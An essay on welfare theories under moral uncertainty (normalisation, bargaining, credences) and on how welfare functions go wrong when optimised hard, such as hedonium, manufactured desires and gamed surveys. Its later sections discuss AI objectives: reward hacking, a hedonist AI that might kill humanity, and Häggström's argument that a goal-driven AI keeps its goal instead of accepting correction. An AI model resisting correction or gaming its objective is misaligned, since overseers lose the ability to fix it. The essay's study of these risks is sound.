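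The case for variance rests on the idea that equally likely theories should have "equal say" in a decision. A theory on which every option is equally good can never affect a choice, so we can measure another theory's influence by its distance from that one. If we plot each theory as a point, with one coordinate for the value it assigns to each option, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of those values, so theories with equal influence have equal variance.

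In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also define a theory's influence by how much a little extra credence in it would improve the decision by the theory's own standard. They show that several methods, including Lockhart's, can be justified under reasonable assumptions about one definition or the other, but only variance can be justified under both. That is a fairly good argument for variance if equal say is the right goal. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so they use equal say only where the theories' units have no true comparison. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues speculate that variance could also help combine goods that can't be compared directly, so a hybrid theorist with no exchange rate between bliss and friendship could use it too.

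Some objective list theorists would object that their theory ranks lives but doesn't measure the gaps between them. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues suggest the Borda rule, on which a life gets one point for each life ranked below it and loses one for each ranked above it. If we applied this rule to all four theories, the busy life would average 0.5, the hermit 0 and the householder −0.5. The choice of method can therefore decide which life comes first, since each of the three does so on some method with the same four theories and the same credences. This isn't a good reason to use the Borda rule for hedonism, because the rule discards information about the size of the gaps.

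### Bargaining between theories

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which delegates represent the competing theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, make the idea precise using John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Each theory's gain from an option is its score minus its score for a fallback, the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. The best option has the highest product of gains, each raised to the power of the credence in that theory:

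N = (gain₁)^p₁ × (gain₂)^p₂ × …

With equal credences, we can compare options by simply multiplying the gains. Suppose the fallback is a dull life full of craving that scores −40 on tranquilism and 0 on everything else:

- Busy life: 25 × 10 × 10 × 8 = 20,000
- Hermit: 58 × 37 × 4 × 2 = 17,168
- Householder: 16 × 36 × 9 × 7 = 36,288

The householder ranks first again, and this time we didn't need a common unit. If we multiplied every hedonist score by ten, all three products would be ten times as large, so their order would stay the same.

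The fallback is hard to choose because theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no real outcome of failed talks to use. If the dull life scored 15 for pleasure instead of 0, the householder's gain on hedonism would be only 1. The hermit would then win with a product of 12,728, ahead of the busy life with 8,000 and the householder with 2,268. Each theory's worst score is another natural fallback, but it makes all three products 0, because each life is the worst on at least one theory. If the woman could choose a lottery, as the method usually allows, the method's strange advice would be to take one with about a 52% chance of the householder's life, 33% of the hermit's and 15% of the busy one.

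She could also split her time. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes a version of bargaining in which each theory's representative gets a share of the person's resources that matches her credence in the theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that many donors already divide their money between causes this way. But the parts can combine badly. In one of their examples, a donor torn between two theories gives half her money to increasing births and half to preventing them, and the two gifts cancel out. She should instead fund malaria nets, which both theories rate above doing nothing. Similarly, someone who spent every other week in silent retreat might never reach deep absorption and might also lose her job. Representatives who knew this would settle on something else, perhaps the householder's life.

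In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected value. In the published paper, they call it an open question which is better. The example supports their caution, since changing the fallback changed the winner, just as changing the units did.

### Counting calm more than once

Calm adds to the householder's score more than once, because it is mildly pleasant, it is free of craving, and an objective list may include equanimity. One might suspect that she wins only because we counted calm three times.

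Counting the value of calm under each rival theory isn't double counting, because the theories are competing answers to why calm is good and each score applies only if its theory is right. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether it will be rainy or scorching can count an umbrella's usefulness in both kinds of weather, as long as she weights each by its probability.

Within a single hybrid theory, double counting can be a mistake. Suppose a theorist gives an hour of calm one point for pleasure, one for lack of craving and one for equanimity. If she thinks equanimity is good only because it is pleasant and free of craving, she has counted those goods twice and should remove equanimity from the list.

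Listing versions of the same theory separately can also cause double counting. Suppose we list felt-quality hedonism and attitude hedonism separately and give all five theories equal credence. Hedonism now has 40% in total, and if its two versions give these lives the same scores, the hermit beats the householder by 0.60 to 0.53 on the rescaled scores, even though nothing about the lives or the arguments has changed. We can avoid this by deciding how likely hedonism is as a whole and dividing that credence between its versions, which leaves the original result unchanged.

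MacAskill and colleagues warn against another form of double counting. Someone who thinks the hermit's life is empty may lower her credence in hedonism for that reason, and then also reject any way of combining theories that ranks the hermit first. She would be using the same intuition twice, when it should affect only her credences.

### Which lives are on the list

The rescaled scores depend on which lives we compare. If we remove the hermit, the busy life beats the householder by 0.75 to 0.25, although the householder came first among all three. With only two options, rescaling stretches the gap between them to the full range on every theory, so the householder's lead of 26 points on tranquilism now counts for no more than the busy life's lead of 1 point on preference theory.

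Adding a life can have a similar effect. We could add a cheerful man who, like Scanlon's, has false friends, and whose work has failed without his knowing. He scores 20 on hedonism, −20 on tranquilism, and −50 on both preference theory and objective list theory. His life is worse than the hermit's on all four theories, so nobody should choose it. But including it makes the other gaps on the last two theories small by comparison, and the hermit then beats the householder by 0.95 to 0.73. Equalising the variance gives the same winner in both cases.

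Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid this by normalising across all the choices a person might face, not just the current one. They note that normalising each choice separately can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Separate normalisation also prevents a decision from mattering more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer it, mainly because nobody knows where a given life falls among all possible lives. They accept that the winner may change when an option disappears. In elections, this kind of rule encourages people to vote dishonestly, but that problem doesn't arise when the rankings come from theories instead of voters.

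For a welfare measure, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have the better argument, because a life's score shouldn't change when someone adds another life to the comparison. A researcher could make their approach usable by fixing a reference set in advance, such as a representative sample of actual lives plus some experienced meditators. She would have to weight the sample so that a hundred nearly identical lives didn't distort the variance by counting as a hundred separate options. Her choice of sample would still affect the results, but she couldn't change it afterwards to get the ones she wanted.

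### Where the credences come from

A more basic objection is that the credences are arbitrary. There is no record of past ethical theories turning out true or false, so nobody can show that 25% is a better credence in hedonism than 30%.

Someone who applies hedonism without using credences is still acting as if her credence in it were 100%, which is harder to defend than 25%. A precise credence isn't always necessary. If she puts hedonism somewhere between 10% and 30%, her whole range is below the 35% threshold on the rescaled scores, so the range is enough to decide. A range of 20% to 50% includes the threshold and doesn't settle the question, and it would be more honest to say so than to pick a number in the middle.

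It helps to check every theory this way. Suppose hedonism stays at 25%, and preference theory and objective list theory equally share whatever tranquilism doesn't get. The householder then ranks below the busy life once credence in tranquilism drops below about 16%. The compromise is therefore less neutral than it looks, because someone who thinks Gloor is almost certainly wrong about craving should choose the busy life.

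## Checking what each function rewards when it is optimised hard

The woman choosing between three lives would end up with a familiar kind of life whichever she chose, so a flaw in her welfare function could do only limited harm. Someone with far more power could produce whatever scored highest with her resources, however strange.

A function can rank ordinary lives well because the things it counts usually come with things it leaves out. Pleasant lives tend to include friends, for example, because most people enjoy having friends. But someone who maximises only pleasure has no reason to keep her friends if she can get the same pleasure more easily without them.

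The energy needed to support each subject matters as much as its welfare level. Suppose that 1,000 units of energy can support either 100 people at a welfare level of 50 or 100,000 tiny devices at a level of 1. The people's total welfare is 5,000 and the devices' is 100,000, which is twenty times as much. The oyster's total exceeded the human's in much the same way, except that the oyster's came from a very long life instead of large numbers.

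*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares this problem to "reward hacking" in AI, where a system earns reward in a way that is formally valid but that its designer didn't intend. Bentham accepted that the simple game of push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. People who disagree usually want to add a higher goal, but unless they specify it fully, a maximiser can still find an easy way to meet it.

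### Hedonism and hedonium

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, used "hedonium" for computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its painful counterpart. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and spent a significant share of its resources on either, human and animal lives would hardly affect the total:

Net pleasure ≈ (hedonium × H) − (dolorium × D)

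Here *H* and *D* are the pleasure and pain produced per unit of energy. Shulman expects them to be equal, because he thinks human pain can be stronger than human pleasure for evolutionary reasons that wouldn't apply to artificial minds. One reader replied that pain may be easier to produce, since far more physical states are deadly than healthy. If Shulman is right, a civilisation able to make bliss on this scale could make just as much agony.

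Hedonium probably wouldn't resemble a happy person. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom (2014) describes an AI whose final goal is hedonism and which leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require. It might simulate reward circuitry without memory, perception or language. It might also look up stored answers instead of repeating computations, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

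Shortcuts like these are safe only if the AI has the right theory of pleasure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, AI systems that use a language model to plan and act, probably have no sensory pleasure if pleasure is a felt tone. An attitude theory could imply that they do. The two theories mostly agree about jhanic joy, but the choice between them could determine whether a galaxy of hedonium contains any pleasure.

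A hedonist can accept that hedonium would be the best outcome. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes the duty that would seem to follow, to send out self-replicating probes that spread hedonium at close to the speed of light. This position is consistent, but it makes hedonism a dangerous goal to give to anything powerful. Häggström (2014) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that "a likely consequence is that we all die", because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

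Bostrom suggested a compromise, which Häggström (2021) discusses in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. We could keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies into hedonium. This would reduce the possible bliss by only about a billionth of one per cent. But a strict hedonist would have to refuse, because turning the Milky Way into hedonium as well would produce far more pleasure than its inhabitants could ever feel. Anyone who accepts the compromise therefore values something besides total pleasure.

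A hedonist could instead count only the pleasure of people who already exist. Hedonium would then have value only if it benefited them, so a maximiser would have no reason to replace them with it. But the maximiser might still reduce each of them to permanent bliss and little else. The hedonist would also need another rule to count the suffering of people who aren't born yet.

### Desires made to order

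According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, "utilitronium" can refer to matter arranged to produce whatever a theory values, including satisfied preferences. Satisfying preferences may take even fewer resources than producing pleasure. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. If we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, Ann's life scores 10, while eleven minds with one such satisfied desire each would score 11 in total.

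Preference theorists can exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsessive wish to count every blade of grass on a lawn. Shulman and Bostrom say that how much this helps depends on how strict the test of reasonableness is. A strict test would exclude the red-button desire, but whoever applied it would be judging what is worth wanting, and preference theorists had hoped to leave that to the person who has the desire.

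They can also require people to endorse their desires, or to feel joy when they get what they want. A designer could probably build in those reactions too. Shulman and Bostrom add that virtual reality could provide close analogues of love, knowledge and achievement, so even minds with humanlike desires might be very easy to satisfy.

Antifrustrationism handles manufactured desires better, because creating and satisfying a new desire adds nothing to the score. But frustrated desires still lower the score, so a maximiser would have a reason to remove them by changing people. If Ann can't finish her novel, a pill that stops her wanting to finish it would raise her score.

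We could prevent that by judging each outcome by the desires people had before anyone interfered with them. Ann wanted to write the novel, so taking away her wish would not count as granting it. This is probably the best repair for preference theory, but it gives people's current desires too much authority. A beginner who would come to love meditation may not want to change now. And if we apply the rule for decades, we will be judging a sixty-year-old's life by the desires they had at twenty.

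### The empty world

If the function only subtracts points for cravings, an empty world scores 0, and no world can score higher. A world of a billion happy people scores below 0 if even one of them craves a cigarette. Restricting the function to existing people doesn't solve the problem, because killing them painlessly would also end their cravings.

Gloor accepts that an empty world might be better in one sense, but denies that this settles what anyone should do. Existing people have goals, which can give us stronger reasons, including reasons to cooperate with people who want to live. These reasons don't straightforwardly apply to people who might never exist, and under tranquilism, creating new happy beings is never valuable in itself.

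This reply limits tranquilism to judging experiences, which is all Gloor claims for it. Someone who wanted to maximise a function would still have to decide how much weight to give people's goals relative to their cravings. If both went into one sum, enough cravings could outweigh everyone's wish to live. A right not to be killed would rule out killing everyone, but it would not rule out a world that emptied because people stopped having children.

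Johan Gustafsson makes a related objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise total suffering. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss and then a pinprick. In the other, one person is in torment for a century and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. With a large enough population, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torment, so a negative utilitarian has to choose the outcome with the torment.

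The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* answers that utilitarians who also count pleasure face a similar case. Suppose everyone could have a neutral century followed by one tiny pain. Alternatively, one person could endure a century of torture while everyone else has equal amounts of tiny pains and tiny pleasures, plus two extra tiny pleasures. With enough people, the extra pleasures make up for the torture.

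The Center therefore favours giving extreme suffering priority over any number of minor pains. This avoids both results and seems right when torture is weighed against pinpricks. But it still creates pressure towards an empty world, since the surest way to prevent torture is to have nobody in the world.

### Imposed goods and trained answers

Maximising a simple objective list can mean pursuing only one item on it. Suppose friendship and knowledge each add one point per unit, but a unit of friendship takes five hours and a unit of knowledge takes two. Someone who maximises the total will spend every hour on knowledge. She might also produce strange versions of the goods. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship could perhaps be broken down into loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, and reassembled in its most efficient form.

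The list can also justify forcing goods on people. If friendship counts whether or not the hermit wants it, a maximiser has a reason to force her out of her hut to make friends. Adding autonomy to the list makes this less likely, but enough friendship could still outweigh the loss of autonomy. Giving her a right to refuse works better, because others would then need her permission to intervene, even though the list still counts friendship as good for her.

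We could also count a good towards a person's welfare only if she endorses it. She would have to endorse it beforehand, because someone skilled enough to change her life could probably make her glad of the change afterwards.

Questionnaire scores are much easier to game. Suppose a meditation course costs £200 per person and raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points, while a £2 leaflet persuades people to rate their life satisfaction 2 points higher without changing how they live or feel. The leaflet adds a thousand times as many points per pound.

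Defenders of surveys can rightly reply that the answers matter only as evidence of welfare. But that means we should stop relying on the score once people have a strong incentive to raise it. Coached answers are harder to detect with meditation because the same teacher may train both the feeling and the answer.

### What meditative bliss adds

Meditative bliss needs little more than a quiet place to sit and a lot of practice. If it is as good as some meditators claim, a welfare function that leaves it out ignores one of the large benefits people can get with the fewest resources. But if the function counts it, a maximiser would choose it over almost everything else because it needs so little, and a mistake about its value could spoil a great many lives.

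Suppose an ordinary hour is worth 6 and meditators report that absorption is worth 60. Suppose also that, if they are wrong, it is worth only 3. Replacing an ordinary hour with absorption gains 54 points if the reports are right and loses 3 if they are wrong. The expected gain is positive as long as the probability that they are right, *p*, satisfies:

54 × *p* > 3 × (1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above about 5%. Someone 90% sure the reports were wrong would still replace every hour she could, and would probably make people's lives worse. Trying it for an hour a day would risk little and might show whether the reports were right.

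Evolution gives some reason to take very strong bliss seriously. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter affects its reproduction as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also limit how long ordinary pleasures last. A method that got around these limits could produce far more pleasure than people normally feel, though this doesn't show that meditation is such a method.

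Equanimity creates a different risk. If a function scores it highly whatever is happening to the person, teaching prisoners not to mind being imprisoned may be an easier way to raise the total than releasing the innocent ones. If cessation scored above an ordinary waking hour, a maximiser could raise the total by keeping people unconscious.

### What writers on AI objectives have concluded

Some early proposals for ethical AI were close to Bentham's sum. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a 2004 method by Anderson and colleagues. For each possible action, their program multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure or displeasure, then chose the action with the greatest net pleasure. This method could be unfair, since it could favour humiliating one person if a group would enjoy it enough.

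*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes models trained to score how pleasant a situation is, using about 23,000 pairs of examples. The researchers tested whether the models ranked situations as people did. This test is sensible for everyday situations, but a model could pass it and still give an absurdly high score to a situation the test didn't include.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. This resembles an informed-preference theory applied to everyone at once, and it assumes that people's improved wishes would be compatible.

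Häggström explains why we shouldn't rely on a very intelligent AI to notice that its function is wrong and correct it. An AI that wants paperclips will judge a new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, so it will usually keep the old one. He allows that it might change its mind if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. But if hedonistic utilitarianism were one of those truths, the AI would have a strong moral reason to make hedonium.

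Even a function aimed at human wellbeing can be specified in many ways. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses one parameter for how much inequality matters and another for how much the number of people matters, and concludes that some people would disagree with any choice of values for them.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) describes hedonist, desire, objective list and perfectionist theories and says that a comprehensive approach would not choose one over the others. Laukkonen also led the 2023 paper on cessation, and some of his co-authors on this one work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They argue that a system that optimises a single proxy, such as happiness, may distort the flourishing it is meant to serve.

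Laukkonen and colleagues don't want to rely on people's immediate preferences either, because users may prefer flattery to the truth. They propose letting people authorise a system to help them pursue their own longer-term goals. For example, someone might ask an assistant to remind her to meditate when she would rather watch television. They contrast this with a developer or government choosing those goals for her.

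This avoids the extremes of any one theory, but the theories will still conflict. If a man with a teenage son at home asks an assistant to help him spend his savings on a year of silent retreat, the assistant has to help, refuse or raise the conflict with him, and each response gives some goods more weight than others. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that designers can't avoid choosing between fundamentally opposed values. They propose sharing that choice among users, communities and institutions, which is probably safer than leaving it to one company but is largely untested. They say that current tests of whether AI helps people flourish mostly use single questions and answers, and they call for studies that follow users over time.

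### Safeguards and their costs

Asking for consent first is the most direct protection against forced bliss and imposed friendship. But we can't ask people who don't exist yet, and a persuasive AI could talk people into agreeing. Some people will also refuse things that would have been very good for them, and people offered jhana may have to decide without knowing what it is like.

Reversibility helps with that last difficulty, because someone can try a ten-day retreat and then decide whether to continue. But if we allowed only reversible changes, we would lose permanent benefits, possibly including the freedom from craving that some Buddhists seek. Some changes are also reversible only in theory, because they remove the person's wish to reverse them.

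Diminishing returns make a function favour a mixture of goods. Suppose we have 100 hours, and each hour produces either 10 units of bliss or 4 of friendship. If we add the units, we should spend all 100 hours on bliss. If we take the square root of each total before adding, the best division is about 71 hours of bliss and 29 of friendship. But diminishing returns may also lead us to undervalue bliss that really is enormous.

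Diminishing returns within each life can make the hedonium problem worse, because every new mind starts where an extra unit of pleasure counts most. Returns would have to diminish across the whole population to prevent this. But then a child's happiness would add less to the total just because many other people were already happy.

Stopping at "good enough" removes the pressure to find the very highest score. But a planner who accepted any policy that keeps everyone at 7 out of 10 or higher would have no reason to move people from 7 to 9, even if she could do so without giving anything up. Hedonium might also pass the threshold, so she would need a further rule, such as choosing the acceptable option that changes people's lives least.

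Using several measures makes them harder to game, provided a high score on one can't make up for a collapse in another. A planner could reject any programme that lowered pleasure, friendship or people's control over their lives. But this rule would also block some good trade-offs, such as a hermit's decision to see less of her friends. If all the measures are questionnaires, a single leaflet could raise every score by changing how people answer, so researchers would also need to look at what people do, which costs more.

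Most of these drawbacks are modest for a voluntary meditation course, because people can agree to a short retreat, leave if it frightens them, and compare it with the rest of their lives before going further. A galaxy of hedonium could not make that comparison, because it would have no memory of any other life.
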